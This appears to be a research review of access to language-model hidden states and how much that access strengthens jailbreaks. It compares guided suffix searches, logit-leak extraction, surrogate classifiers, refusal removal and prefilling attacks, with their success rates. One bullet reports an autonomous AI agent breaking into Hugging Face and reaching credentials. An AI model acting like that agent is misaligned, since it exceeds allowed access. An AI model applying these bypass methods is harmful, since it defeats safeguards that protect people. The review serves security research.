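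Goodfire used to offer similar public access. In 2024 it released a demonstration that let people read and steer features in Llama 3 8B, but it filtered out many harmful features, prompts and answers, as it describes in *Understanding and Steering Llama 3 with Sparse Autoencoders*. Goodfire let safety researchers apply for access to the removed features in its later API, Ember. It has since deprecated its demonstration interface and API, according to a notice from February 2026.

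Goodfire's current product, Silico, is for organisations that want to study their own models. They can request access through Goodfire's *Build AI models the way you write software*, and The Cognitive Revolution's *Thinking in Silico* gives a price of $1,000 per user per month for enterprise customers. Under the *Silico Terms of Use*, customers can upload or connect models, and Goodfire keeps usage records and can suspend anyone who breaks the terms or creates a security risk. A customer who uploads a model already has its weights, so Silico makes the model easier to inspect but doesn't provide access the customer lacked.

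### Auditors

Developers sometimes give outside auditors more access than customers get. Bengio and colleagues mention giving auditors full access before release as one way to find vulnerabilities in open-weight models. Full access could mean handing over the weights or letting auditors work on the developer's own computers, where the developer keeps much more control.

The *NDIF resilient ecosystem* proposal favours structured access, in which outsiders send experiments to a hosted model and can read or change its internals but never receive its weights. A developer that offered this to auditors could record each experiment, restrict which layers they could read, and end access at any time. If it gave them the weights instead, it would have to rely on a contract and the auditors' own security.

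An auditor can still use what they learned after their access ends. A refusal direction takes up only a few kilobytes, and a successful jailbreak is text that anyone can copy. But auditors are few and known to the developer, so they pose much less risk than a public release of the same weights.

### Access by deployment

The table covers only access that an operator grants or that comes with the product.

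| Deployment | Who can read hidden states? | Who can change them? | Can the operator log or revoke access? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Downloaded open-weight model | Anyone able to run it | The same people | No; hosting sites can only remove their own copies |
| Company's own inference server | Administrators, and anyone they give the saved files to | Administrators, sometimes with extra software | Yes, for people using the company's server |
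| Rented GPU | The renter | The renter | The cloud company can log account activity and end the rental, but the renter can move the model elsewhere |
| Managed endpoint | The provider; customers only if the provider returns hidden states | The provider | Yes |
| Chat product on an open-weight model | The company; anyone can read the public base model's | The company; anyone can change their own copy of the base model | Yes for the product, no for the base model |
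| NDIF | Registered users | Registered users, in their own experiments | Yes, since users need a key and experiments run on its computers |
| Neuronpedia | Visitors, mostly as features | Visitors, through steering | Partly; it saves some results and can ban users |
| Goodfire's Silico | Customers, for models they supply | Customers, for models they supply | Yes; it keeps usage records and can suspend accounts |
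| Auditor on the developer's computers | The auditor, as agreed | The auditor, if the agreement allows it | Yes |
| Auditor with a copy of the weights | The auditor | The auditor | Only through the contract |

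## Can hidden states leak from a closed model?

An API reveals a closed model's final hidden state if it returns enough token probabilities. Researchers demonstrated this on OpenAI's models before the company restricted its API in 2024. Hidden states from earlier layers do not leak this way, so an outsider who wants to read them has to obtain the weights or run some of the model's layers on their own hardware.

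| Route | What it could expose | How well documented it is |
|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities from an API | A transformed copy of the final hidden state | Well documented: researchers did it on commercial models and OpenAI confirmed their results |
| Leaked or stolen weights | Every layer | One or two known leaks, in 2023 and 2024 |
| Insiders | Whatever their work lets them read | Expert judgement that the risk is serious |
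| Models on users' devices | Every layer stored on the device | Hypothetical: it follows from where the weights are |
| Inference split across several parties | The layers that each party runs | Hypothetical, with laboratory tests on parts of open models |

### The algebra of the last layer

The scores that a model converts into token probabilities are called logits. Leaving out the added vector b, as the studies of this leak do, they are

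z = Wh

where W is the model's final matrix and h is the final hidden state after normalisation, a rescaling step just before the multiplication. There is one logit for every token in the vocabulary.

The vocabulary is much larger than the hidden state. One of Meta's first Llama models has hidden states of 4,096 numbers and a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens. Each of its 32,000 logits is a weighted sum of the same 4,096 numbers, so every logit vector it can produce lies in a space of at most 4,096 dimensions.

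Suppose a model has two-dimensional hidden states and three tokens, with rows (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1) in W. The hidden state (3, 2) gives the logits 3, 2 and 5. Anyone who knows W can read the hidden state from the first two logits, and the third is always their sum. Probabilities reveal only the differences between logits, but these are enough here, because the third logit minus the second gives the first coordinate, 3, and the third minus the first gives the second coordinate, 2.

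The same holds for a real model if W has full column rank, which means that no two hidden states produce the same logits. In that case

h = (WᵀW)⁻¹Wᵀz.

An attacker who has either the complete logits or the final hidden state then learns nothing new from the other.

An outsider usually doesn't know W, but *Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions* (Nazir, Finlayson and colleagues, 2025) proves that the probabilities still give the hidden state up to a linear map. The attacker needs the probabilities of D + 1 tokens, where D is the width of h. Subtracting one token's log probability from each of the others gives Ah, where A is an unknown D × D matrix. Some information is lost if the chosen tokens have nearly linearly dependent rows in W, so the researchers used about a hundred extra tokens.

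Not knowing A is little obstacle to a guided attack. As long as A is invertible, any linear classifier with weights v that works on h has an exact equivalent on Ah:

v · h = (A⁻ᵀv) · (Ah)

An attacker could therefore collect transformed states for harmful and harmless requests and train a classifier on them. AGILE's two classifiers use the last layer's hidden state at the last token, and the probabilities encode essentially that state. In principle, an API that returned full probabilities would supply AGILE's main signal without the weights. The refusal direction transfers less well to the transformed states because A changes distances and dot products.

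The algebra can recover hidden states only from the last layer. Earlier layers contain non-linear steps, which an outsider can't undo with a matrix. This limits what the attacker gains, since Tan and colleagues' attack worked better with hidden states from several layers than with those from the last layer alone.

### The 2024 attack on OpenAI's models

In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) used this algebra to extract W from commercial models. They sent a model many random prompts and collected the logit vectors in a matrix. At first, each new vector adds a dimension. Once the number of prompts exceeds the width of h, every new vector is a linear combination of earlier ones, so the number of dimensions equals the width. Factoring the matrix then gives W, again up to an unknown linear map.

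They first checked the method on six open models. For five of them, the width they found was off by at most one. For the smallest version of GPT-2, they got 757 instead of 768, because that model effectively uses only 757 dimensions.

The researchers knew of no commercial API that returned complete logits. But OpenAI's API returned the log-probabilities of the five most likely tokens, and it let customers raise or lower any token's score with a setting called logit bias. The researchers could work out the whole logit vector by raising different tokens into the top five.

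With OpenAI's permission, the researchers extracted the final matrix of two small models, ada and babbage, for about $4 and $12. They also found the widths of two versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo for $200 and $800. OpenAI confirmed these widths but asked them not to publish the numbers. The researchers estimated that extracting the full matrices of these two versions would cost about $2,000 and $8,000, but did not do it. Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2024), in *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information*, independently discovered the same weakness and estimated GPT-3.5 Turbo's width at about 4,096.

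A companion post, also called *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024), describes how providers responded. The researchers notified the affected providers in December 2023. Google changed its API after the standard 90-day disclosure period, and OpenAI followed on 3 March 2024. Both limited the use of logit bias and log-probabilities in the same query, which makes the attack more expensive but not impossible. Anthropic's API had never offered logit bias, so it was not vulnerable.

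The attack recovered one layer. Carlini and colleagues saw no immediate practical consequences of knowing that layer and no obvious way to recover a second.

### What APIs have returned since

Some of these options remained after the changes. In June 2025, Nazir and colleagues described OpenAI's API as offering logit bias and the log-probability of the most likely token. An attacker can use the two in separate queries to work out other tokens' probabilities one at a time.

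*Extracting Model Precision from 20 Logprobs*, by Zhang, Rando and colleagues, shows that 20 log-probabilities from a single API call are enough to infer the number format in which a model computes its logits. The method was applied to models including GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.0. Twenty log-probabilities give 19 differences, far too few to determine a hidden state with thousands of entries. All of these models date from 2025 or earlier, so they are weak evidence of what the newest models' APIs return, and providers can change what their APIs return at any time.

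Even where hidden states can still be recovered from a closed model, doing so is a slow way to guide a jailbreak. Nazir and colleagues estimate that reading one final hidden state from GPT-3.5 Turbo takes about 4,600 log-probabilities. The best method that Carlini and colleagues found without log-probabilities uses 3.7 queries per logit, so recovering one state would take about 17,000 queries. An attacker would have to repeat this for every wording they tried, whereas an attacker with the weights needs one forward pass per wording. An attacker who can see some probabilities would do better to track how likely the model is to begin with a refusal.

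The same leak is more useful for recovering hidden text. Nazir and colleagues trained a model to reconstruct a prompt from the transformed hidden states at successive steps of the reply. It recovered 51% of test prompts to Llama 2 Chat word for word, compared with 23% for the best earlier method. It recovered 33% on a newer Llama 3 model. Recovering a system prompt this way could help an attacker target a chatbot built on unmodified public weights, because the attacker could then reproduce its hidden states on their own hardware. This would require the chatbot's API to reveal enough probabilities.

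### Confirmed leaks and other incidents

Leaked weights would expose every layer. RAND (2024), a policy research organisation, identifies at least one permanent leak of a leading model and possibly a second. It cites press reports about a Meta language model in March 2023 and a Mistral model in January 2024.

Several incidents in 2026 sound similar but exposed something else:

- In March, Anthropic accidentally published 500,000 lines of source code for Claude Code, its programming tool, through a packaging error, according to the OECD's *Anthropic Faces AI Model Theft by Chinese Firms* (2026). This was the code of an application that uses the model.
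- In April, Fortune (2026) reported that an unauthorised group had been using Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had restricted to about 40 companies. Anthropic said it was investigating a report of access through a supplier's systems. The group could use the model, which is different from having its weights.
- In September, three US security agencies warned that Chinese companies were distilling American models, as Townsend (2026), in *US Agencies Warn China Is Systematically Extracting Frontier AI Capabilities*, explains. Distillation trains a new model on another model's outputs. The new model has its own weights and hidden states, so it doesn't show the attacker those of the original.
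- An autonomous AI agent, later traced to OpenAI, broke into the model-hosting site Hugging Face. According to ElcomSoft's *An AI agent broke into Hugging Face*, the intruder reached some internal datasets and service credentials, and Hugging Face found no tampering with public models. Copying private weights would be a separate kind of harm, which a check for tampering would not detect.

None of the four is a confirmed theft of a closed model's weights, but that is only mildly reassuring because such a theft could stay secret. Many of the national security experts RAND interviewed said that the vast majority of the most sophisticated state attacks they knew of had never become public. A thief who wanted to study a model's refusals would also have little reason to announce the theft.

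### How well companies protect weights

RAND lists 38 ways to steal a model's weights, from stolen passwords and software flaws to bribery and armed break-ins, and describes five levels of security against increasingly capable attackers. Level 1 is meant to stop amateurs, level 3 organised criminals and insiders, and level 5 a state that has made the company a top-priority target. Most of the 38 methods have already worked against real organisations, though not necessarily AI companies.

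Frontier developers are well short of the top level. The Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* states that current best practice does not reach it. AI Lab Watch, a site critical of the companies, reviewed their published safety policies and found plans for only level 3 or 4, even for powerful future models. In *Security*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, the speaker guessed that most frontier laboratories were between levels 2 and 3, with a few perhaps starting on level 4. The companies don't publish enough to check that guess, and they may not carry out the plans in their policies.

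RAND notes that a frontier model's weights take up terabytes, which makes unauthorised copying easier to detect or prevent. Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) add in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* that a company can keep weights on a few secured servers. Research ideas are harder to contain because they also exist in documents, conversations and people's memories.

### Insiders

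An insider may not need to take the weights. Some employees can run the model and read its hidden states as part of their work. One of them could run a guided search on the company's computers and leave with the finished prompts, which are a few lines of text. Monitoring for terabytes leaving the network would not detect this. In this respect, a jailbreak prompt is more like the research ideas that Brass-Gershovich and colleagues discuss than like model weights.

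This scenario is hypothetical, but RAND interviewed 32 experts, including security staff from frontier AI companies, and they generally agreed that insiders are a significant source of risk, though they disagreed about many kinds of attack. They were concerned about theft of the weights, however, which would give the thief far more than a few jailbreaks. An employee who runs a search on company hardware also risks leaving a record of it, unlike someone working on a stolen copy.

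### Models on devices and split inference

A company can ship a model's weights inside a phone or laptop without publishing them. Encryption and secure chips may delay extraction, but they have to withstand an owner with physical access to the device and unlimited time. An owner who extracts the weights can read that model's hidden states at every layer, but not those of a larger model that the company runs only on its own servers.

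Split inference exposes only part of the model to each party. A device might run the first layers and send their hidden states to a server, or several companies might each run a block of layers. Each party has the weights for its own block and receives hidden states from the party before it. It can read some hidden states in normal operation, unless the system uses special cryptography or hardware to hide them.

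How much an attacker can do with a few layers depends on which layers determine whether the model refuses. Noirot Ferrand, Beugin and colleagues (2025) studied this in *Targeting Alignment*, using five open models with about 7 to 9 billion parameters. They kept only the first layers of each model and trained a simple classifier on the last hidden state from those layers to predict whether the complete model would refuse. They called the result a surrogate classifier.

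They measured agreement with the complete model by the F1 score:

F1 = TP / (TP + ½(FP + FN))

TP is the number of refusals the surrogate predicted correctly, FP the number it predicted that did not occur, and FN the number it missed. A perfect surrogate scores 100%. The best surrogates scored above 80% with only the first 20% of the layers. Some middle layers also separated harmful and harmless requests more clearly than the last layer did, which is another reason an API that reveals only the final hidden state is a limited source of information.

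These scores are for ordinary requests, and jailbreaks were harder to predict. The researchers ran GCG on the complete models and checked whether the successful prompts also worked on the surrogates. The results levelled off only when a surrogate had at least half of the layers. Some surrogates also needed more layers when the test requests came from a different dataset. Gemma 7B's surrogate reached an F1 score of 90% with 20% of the layers on familiar data, but needed 50% of the layers to do so on the other dataset.

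Noirot Ferrand and colleagues then ran GCG on the surrogates and tried the resulting prompts on the full models. Prompts found with a surrogate made from half of Llama 2 7B succeeded 70% of the time, compared with 22% when they attacked the whole model directly. The search had a simpler goal on the surrogate because it only had to change a classification, not produce a particular opening phrase. Attacking the surrogate also used about half the memory.

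The improvement on Llama 2 is the most favourable case. Direct attacks on the Qwen and Granite models already succeeded more than 90% of the time, which left little room for improvement. The classifier that judged success checked only whether the model had refused, so some successes may have been useless answers. The researchers had the full weights and used them to label the training prompts by how each model responded. Someone with only the first layers could get the same labels by sending those prompts to the product and reading its replies.

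For split inference, this suggests that keeping the second half of a model on a private server may not stop someone with the first half from preparing jailbreaks for the whole model. The first fifth would be much less useful. Every surrogate started at the first layer, so the study doesn't show what someone could do with the weights of a middle block alone. But a company that runs such a block receives hidden states from the layers before it. If it can send its own prompts through the system, it could train a classifier on those states and use it to compare wordings, much as AGILE does with the last layer.

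## How much does seeing hidden states add to a text jailbreak?

Reading a model's hidden states can make a suffix search much more successful against that same model. In the two clearest comparisons on Llama models, it raised the success rate by 17 to 48 percentage points. It has helped genetic searches only a little, and when a language model rewrites the request, most of the success comes from the rewriting. All these tests used small models, most released in 2023 or 2024.

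Few studies run the exact comparison needed to isolate the value of hidden states: the same attack with and without them, on the same model and requests, scored by the same judge.

### Suffix searches

In 2024, Lin and colleagues ran one of the largest comparisons. They used GCG to attack five models with 520 harmful requests from AdvBench, a standard test set. They then repeated the attack but changed the search's goal from producing a phrase of agreement to moving the request's last-layer hidden state toward the harmless centre. They made the same comparison with AutoDAN, the genetic search. The HarmBench classifier judged all the answers.

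| Success rate (%) | Request alone | GCG | Guided GCG | AutoDAN | Guided AutoDAN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0.2 | 41.0 | 69.4 | 13.1 | 15.0 |
| Llama 2 13B | 0.2 | 26.2 | 62.3 | 5.2 | 4.8 |
| Llama 3 8B | 1.4 | 57.1 | 73.9 | 1.9 | 8.7 |
| Vicuna 7B | 3.9 | 99.6 | 98.9 | 99.4 | 99.4 |
| Gemma 7B | 4.8 | 62.3 | 80.8 | 59.8 | 46.2 |

Guidance helped GCG on every model except Vicuna, where the plain attack already worked almost every time. The gains on the other models were 17 to 36 points, which is far too large to be chance with 520 requests per model. A longer search doesn't explain the gains either, because the guided version ran for fewer steps than plain GCG.

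The largest gain is reported in *Stronger Universal and Transferable Attacks by Suppressing Refusals* (Huang, Shah and colleagues, 2025), which tested attacks on Llama 3 8B with 50 AdvBench requests. Its method, IRIS, keeps GCG's original objective and adds a penalty when the prompt's hidden states point along the refusal direction. IRIS succeeded on 29 of the 50 requests, compared with one for GCG alone.

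Part of that result depended on write access, because the researchers chose the opening words that the search aimed for by suppressing the refusal direction inside the model and recording how it then answered. When they used GCG's standard opening instead, IRIS succeeded on 25 requests. Reading hidden states therefore accounts for 48 of the 56 points of improvement.

The choice of signal mattered too. When Huang and colleagues replaced the refusal direction with features from a sparse autoencoder, the success rate on Llama 3 was only 16%. Using both gave 30%, still lower than the refusal direction alone.

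Attention scores, another internal signal, seem to help less. Ben-Tov, Geva and Sharif (2025), in *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers*, found that GCG suffixes work mainly by dominating the model's attention at the template tokens just before its answer. When they blocked attention from the suffix to those tokens, the jailbreaks consistently failed. They then changed GCG's goal to reward this dominance, prepared each suffix on a single request, and measured how often it worked on hundreds of others.

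The average success rate rose from 11.2% to 20.9% on Gemma 2 2B, from 2.1% to 9.5% on Llama 3.1 8B, and from 35.1% to 38.6% on the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5, where the gain is within the experiment's margin of error. Ben-Tov and colleagues also ran GCG with its ordinary goal but started the search from a handwritten jailbreak instead of a row of exclamation marks. The gains were mostly similar, so an attacker could have got much of the benefit without attention scores.

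### Why genetic searches gain less

In Lin and colleagues' tests with AutoDAN, hidden-state guidance raised successes from 10 to 45 out of 520 on Llama 3 but cut them from 311 to 240 on Gemma 7B. The differences on the other three models were too small to mean much. The guided version had three times as many steps as plain AutoDAN, which should have favoured it.

Lin and colleagues attribute this to how the two searches work. GCG improves its score smoothly, so a better score leads to a better prompt. AutoDAN produces random variations, so its successes depend more on luck than on steadily improving the score. The measured hidden states fit this explanation. On Llama 2 7B, failed GCG prompts ended an average of 72.6 units from the harmless centre without guidance and 32.6 with it. For AutoDAN, guidance only reduced the distance from 74.9 to 68.8.

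Huang and colleagues also found no sign of a large gain when they tested SCAV, an attack that guides AutoDAN with a classifier trained on hidden states. On Llama 3 8B, it succeeded on two requests out of 50, compared with one for plain AutoDAN. This is weak evidence because both attacks succeeded so rarely.

### What else could explain the gains

The simplest explanation for guided GCG's success is that moving a prompt's hidden state toward the harmless centre makes the model more likely to answer. This fits the results of *The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States* (2026), which compared a model's default state with five states based on the Big Five personality traits, using 50 requests in each. Across the six states, average position along a refusal-related axis correlated with attack success rate (r = 0.94). But six states is a small sample, and the researchers had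 fitted the axis to separate successful jailbreaks from failed ones. They do not claim that the position causes the success.

Lin and colleagues' measurements show that a prompt's position in hidden-state space doesn't alone determine whether it succeeds. On Llama 2 7B, the guided prompts that failed were 32.6 units from the harmless centre, closer than the plain GCG prompts that succeeded, which were 45.5 units away. Guidance also improved GCG by 18 points on Gemma 7B, where the harmful and harmless clusters overlapped, so the direction between them should have been of little use.

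One possible reason is that GCG's ordinary goal is a poor one, so many alternatives would improve on it. As evidence, Huang and colleagues found that a suffix GCG had prepared for one request worked better, on average, on other requests than on that one. This could not have happened if the search had been finding the best suffix for each request.

They also found a way to improve GCG without using hidden states. They prepared one suffix for each of 50 requests, tried every suffix on all 50, and kept the one that worked most often. On Llama 2, this suffix succeeded on 88% of the requests, compared with 34% when each request used its own suffix. On Llama 3, the rate rose from 2% to 18%. They chose and scored the suffix on the same requests, which slightly inflates the result. The 54-point gain on Llama 2 is still larger than any that Lin and colleagues got from hidden states, but on Llama 3,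 guidance from hidden states helped much more than selecting the best suffix.

The rule for ending a search can matter just as much. In a smaller test with 100 requests, Lin and colleagues ran plain GCG on Llama 3 8B. It succeeded 10% of the time when they ran the search to the end and tested only the final suffix, and 60% when they checked the model's answers along the way and stopped at the first success. Stopping early made no difference on Llama 2 13B.

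Lin and colleagues used early stopping for both versions of each attack in their main comparison, so the comparison doesn't obviously favour guidance. But with early stopping, a request counts as broken if any prompt checked during a long search succeeded. The same classifier decided when to stop and whether the attack had worked, so each check was another chance for a false positive to count as a success. They added early stopping partly because guided prompts tended to drift off topic, and they don't report how guided GCG performs without it.

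### When a missing refusal counts as success

Cakar and colleagues compared plain GCG with five versions guided by the refusal direction on Llama 2 7B, and the results depended almost entirely on which judge scored the answers. The guided versions differed in where they measured the direction, or in whether they aimed for a score of zero or the lowest possible score. Each suffix had to work on every request, and all the searches were equally short. They scored the same answers with three judges: a list of refusal phrases, the safety classifier Llama Guard, and HarmBench.

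| Success rate on Llama 2 7B (%) | No refusal phrase | Llama Guard | HarmBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 39 | 0 | 0 |
| Plain GCG | 76 | 0 | 0 |
| Guided, one layer and one token | 84 | 6 | 4 |
| The same, aiming below zero | 81 | 3 | 3 |
| Guided, one layer and all tokens | 81 | 3 | 1 |
| Guided, all layers and one token | 76 | 0 | 0 |
| Guided, all layers and all tokens | 91 | 9 | 1 |
| Refusal direction removed from the model | 98 | 54 | 62 |

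By the phrase list, the best guided suffix beat plain GCG by 15 points. By HarmBench, it beat plain GCG by one point.

With no attack, neither classifier found any harmful answers from Llama 2, so the model was presumably refusing in words that were not on the list. A suffix can raise the phrase-list score further by making the model apologise differently, change the subject or produce nonsense.

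Guided suffixes may be especially prone to this error. Cakar and colleagues' search rewarded only a weaker refusal signal, not whether the model answered the question. Plain GCG optimizes for the opening words of a relevant answer, and IRIS kept that objective alongside its hidden-state penalty. This could be one reason IRIS did so much better, but the two studies also used different models, judges and search lengths, and IRIS prepared a separate suffix for each request.

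The choice of judge also changes which guided version ranks best. Cakar and colleagues conclude that suppressing refusal across all layers and tokens works better than targeting one place, and suggest that refusal may be spread through the network. Results from the phrase list and Llama Guard fit that ranking, but under HarmBench the version that targets one layer and one token comes first, with 4% against 1%. Each version had only one suffix, so differences this small don't show which is better.

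A headline rate of 91% is therefore a poor guide to how many harmful answers an attacker would get. But the low HarmBench scores are weak evidence that guidance is useless. Plain GCG scored zero here, but Lin and colleagues' version succeeded on 41% of requests to the same model, with a HarmBench classifier as judge. They let it search longer, prepare a separate suffix for each request and stop at the first success. Cakar and colleagues' searches were probably too short, and their task too hard, for either kind of attack to work.

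Judges can also miss harmful answers. Huang and colleagues used an earlier version of Llama Guard as their judge and checked some of its decisions by hand. It often missed harmful answers in foreign languages, fake news articles and hateful speeches. They estimate that it missed two to three times as many successes for IRIS as for the unguided attacks, so their comparison may understate how much guidance helps.

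### The Gemma 3 results

Cakar and colleagues' paper also reports attacks on four sizes of Google's Gemma 3. The success rate fell steadily with size:

| Model | Success rate, by phrase list (%) |
|---|---|
| Gemma 3 270M | 100 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 57.7 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 33.6 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0 |

These figures do not show how useful hidden states are, because the attack, Soft-GCG, did not use them. Soft-GCG is a faster suffix search that aims for particular words in the model's output, and there was no version guided by hidden states to compare it with. The researchers scored it only with the phrase list, and the smallest model became incoherent under attack, so its 100% score means very little.

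Cakar and colleagues say in their abstract that larger models resist both attacks on hidden states and ordinary suffixes, but they ran the guided attack only on Llama 2 7B. They also suggest, without testing this, that larger models may spread refusal over more dimensions. The 12-billion-parameter result does suggest that a short suffix search fails on some larger models. A longer search might succeed, but the researchers chose not to run one for cost and safety reasons.

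### Attacks that rewrite the request

AGILE has some of the highest success rates of any guided attack, but hidden states account for less than half of its success. Wang and colleagues tested it on 200 HarmBench requests and six open models with about 3 to 9 billion parameters. It succeeded on 68.5% to 89.0% of the requests, depending on the model. A GPT model scored each answer from 1 to 5, and only a 5 counted as a success.

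AGILE beat all ten other attacks on five models, by 3 to 20 points, but was 6.5 points behind AutoDAN on Llama 3.1 8B. It beat the best attack that used only the target's replies by 9.5 to 49 points. These leads don't measure how much the hidden states add, because none of the other attacks is the same as AGILE without them.

The ablation study, which tested the attack with parts removed or added, is more informative. Sending the harmful requests unchanged rarely worked. The first stage, the fictional rewriting, produced most of the improvement and needs no access to the target's internals. The second stage, the guided edits, added what Wang and colleagues call a "more gentle" increase.

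They also tried removing parts of the first stage while keeping the guided edits:

| Success rate (%) | Full AGILE | Without the invented conversation | Without the rewriting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 76.0 | 76.0 | 55.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 68.5 | 68.5 | 42.5 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 72.5 | 78.0 | 45.5 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 89.0 | 80.0 | 80.5 |
| GLM-4 9B | 76.0 | 82.0 | 75.0 |
| Phi-4 Mini | 73.0 | 71.0 | 45.0 |

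Removing the rewriting lowered the success rate by more than 20 points on four of the models, by 8.5 points on Qwen, and hardly at all on GLM-4. Removing the invented conversation had no consistent effect.

Placing the edits by attention scores instead of at random added 0 to 6.5 points. This measures only the value of the attention scores, because the random version still used hidden states to choose the words to put there.

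The researchers don't report a test with the same number of edits but with both the places and the words chosen at random, which they would need to measure the full effect of the hidden-state signal. The gain from the second stage therefore combines the effect of making any edits with the effect of guiding them. Guidance contributes less than that gain if random edits help the attack, and more if they harm it.

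Wang and colleagues found that making too many guided edits reduced the success rate, probably because the request lost its meaning. In one case, Llama 3 answered a heavily edited request about shoplifting with a whimsical story that would not have helped anyone shoplift. The judge gave it a 4, which counted as a failure but would have counted as a success under a more lenient threshold.

AGILE also had advantages that have nothing to do with hidden states. It used an uncensored model to rewrite prompts because Llama 3 often refused, while the competing attacks that needed a helper model used the ordinary Llama 3. It also produced 25 candidate prompts per request and counted the best result. Its success rate per prompt was much lower. For misinformation and harassment it was almost always below 10%, and for three of the other four categories the median was between 10% and 40%. If attempts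 were independent, a 5% success rate per prompt would give about a 72% chance of at least one success in 25 tries.

The competing attacks had different budgets, and some were quite small. GCG, for example, ran for a fifth as many steps as it did in Lin and colleagues' tests.

### How large is the gain?

The reported gains are hard to combine because researchers disagree about how well the unguided attack works. Plain GCG has had four very different success rates on Llama 3 8B alone:

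| Test | Requests | Judge | Success rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues | 50 from AdvBench | Llama Guard 2 | 2 |
| Lin and colleagues, without early stopping | 100 from AdvBench | HarmBench classifier | 10 |
| Wang and colleagues | 200 from HarmBench | GPT model, top score only | 35 |
| Lin and colleagues, with early stopping | 520 from AdvBench | HarmBench classifier | 57.1 |

The highest rate is 55 points above the lowest, a bigger difference than reading hidden states made in any of these studies. Besides the judge, one reason is that Huang and colleagues gave their models a system prompt with safety instructions. They report that leaving it out raised AutoDAN's success rate from 0% to 32% in one case. An attack that starts at 2% has much more room to improve than one that starts at 57%, so the 48-point gain on Llama 3 and Lin and colleagues' 17-point gain on the same model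 may not conflict.

Hidden states probably add tens of percentage points to the success rate of a gradient-based suffix search on a small Llama model, though better selection or a better starting point may provide some of that gain without them. For a genetic search, the average gain is close to zero. When a language model rewrites the request, the gain is probably modest, but nobody has measured it separately.

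It is unclear whether these estimates apply to current models. The largest model in any of the comparisons is Llama 2 13B, from 2023, while some open-weight models have hundreds of billions of parameters. Newer safety training could make refusal harder to suppress through text, which would reduce the gain from seeing hidden states. It could also increase the gain by making unguided attacks fail more often, as seems to have happened with Llama 3 in Huang and colleagues' tests.

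## If the attacker already has the weights, does a text jailbreak matter?

A text jailbreak matters little to someone who runs the model themselves. They can remove its refusals once and then ask it anything, while a guided prompt requires either a new search for each request or a long search for a suffix that works on many requests. A guided prompt is still useful to an attacker who can read hidden states but not change them, or who wants a prompt to use on a different model.

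### Changing the model instead of the prompt

Refusal removal, also called abliteration, edits the weights so that the model can no longer express its refusal direction. Fine-tuning trains the model further on examples of compliance. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues, 2025) showed that 51 examples can be enough.

In prefilling, the attacker writes the first words of the model's answer and lets the model continue, without changing the weights. Safety training mostly makes refusal likely at the start of an answer, so a model that appears to have already agreed is less likely to refuse.

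None of these routes needs a separate search for each request. Young reports that finding a good edit for a model with 22 to 32 billion parameters took a median of 18 minutes on one data-centre GPU, or 81 minutes with a more elaborate method. AGILE took almost 8 minutes per request on much smaller models, though on a slower card. The 18-minute edit would therefore probably save time after two or three requests.

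Many attackers can skip even this step. Casper and colleagues count thousands of open-weight text models fine-tuned specifically to disable safeguards, and Hugging Face hosts many models with refusal already removed.

### How the routes compare with guided text

Cakar and colleagues made the most direct comparison, on Llama 2 7B. As scored by the HarmBench judge, removing the refusal direction produced harmful answers to 62% of requests, while suffixes guided by the same direction did so for 0 to 4%. They removed the direction from the hidden states while the model was running, which has essentially the same effect as editing it out of the weights.

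The gap is partly due to how little they searched, since Lin and colleagues' longer guided search reached 69% on the same model. The requests were different, so the two figures don't show that guided text is better, but they do suggest that on this model a patient attacker could get about as far with text as with removal, using much more computation. According to Cakar and colleagues, Arditi and colleagues also found that removal was at least as successful as plain GCG and took far less computation.

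Researchers have tested prefilling on much larger and newer models than Llama 2. *Exposing the Systematic Vulnerability of Open-Weight Models to Prefill Attacks* (Struppek, Gleave and Pelrine, 2026) tested 23 kinds of opening on 50 open-weight models, with five versions of each opening for every request. The main test set contained 179 requests, mostly about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. An attempt counted as successful only if two separate judges both found the answer gave substantial help.

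The most effective single kind of opening succeeded on 74% of requests to GLM-4.7 and more than 90% of requests to Kimi K2 Thinking, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS. An attacker who tried all 23 kinds would have succeeded on nearly every request to almost every model. The main exception was Qwen3-Next Thinking, where the attacker would have succeeded on 75% of requests. Larger models were generally no more resistant than smaller ones.

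Trying every prefilling attack took 115 attempts per request, so Struppek and colleagues also sent each request 115 times without a prefilled opening. DeepSeek-R1 still gave a harmful answer to 83% of the requests, so prefilling added little to its final rate. Prefilling made a large difference for Kimi K2 Thinking, which refused much more consistently without it.

### Refusal removal on newer models

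Guided text jailbreaks could become more useful if newer safety training made refusal hard to edit out of a model. The developer of one removal method reported that the older technique, removing a refusal direction, increasingly fails on recent models. Young tested this on five pairs of older and newer open models, using the same search budget for each, and used an automatic judge to count how many of 972 held-out harmful requests each edited model still refused.

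Most of the methods removed one or more refusal directions. The other, arbitrary-rank ablation (ARA), adjusts the weights so that harmful requests produce internal outputs like those of harmless ones, without looking for a direction. The table gives the change in refusal from the older model to the newer one, in percentage points, so a positive number means the newer model refused more.

| Older and newer model | Before editing | After removing directions (average) | After ARA |
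|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 32B, Qwen 3.8 27B | +13.1 | +10.7 | +34.4 |
| Gemma 2 27B, Gemma 4 31B | +1.0 | +4.7 | −26.0 |
| OLMo 2 32B, OLMo 3.1 32B | +0.8 | +36.9 | −2.5 |
| Mistral Small 2409, Mistral Small 3.2 | +17.9 | −1.2 | −0.7 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, Qwen 3.5 4B | +16.4 | +17.3 | +14.2 |

Removal became harder in some cases and easier in others. The change ranged from −1 to +37 points for direction-based methods and from −26 to +34 for ARA. Mistral's newer model refused far more often than its predecessor before editing, but this advantage disappeared afterwards.

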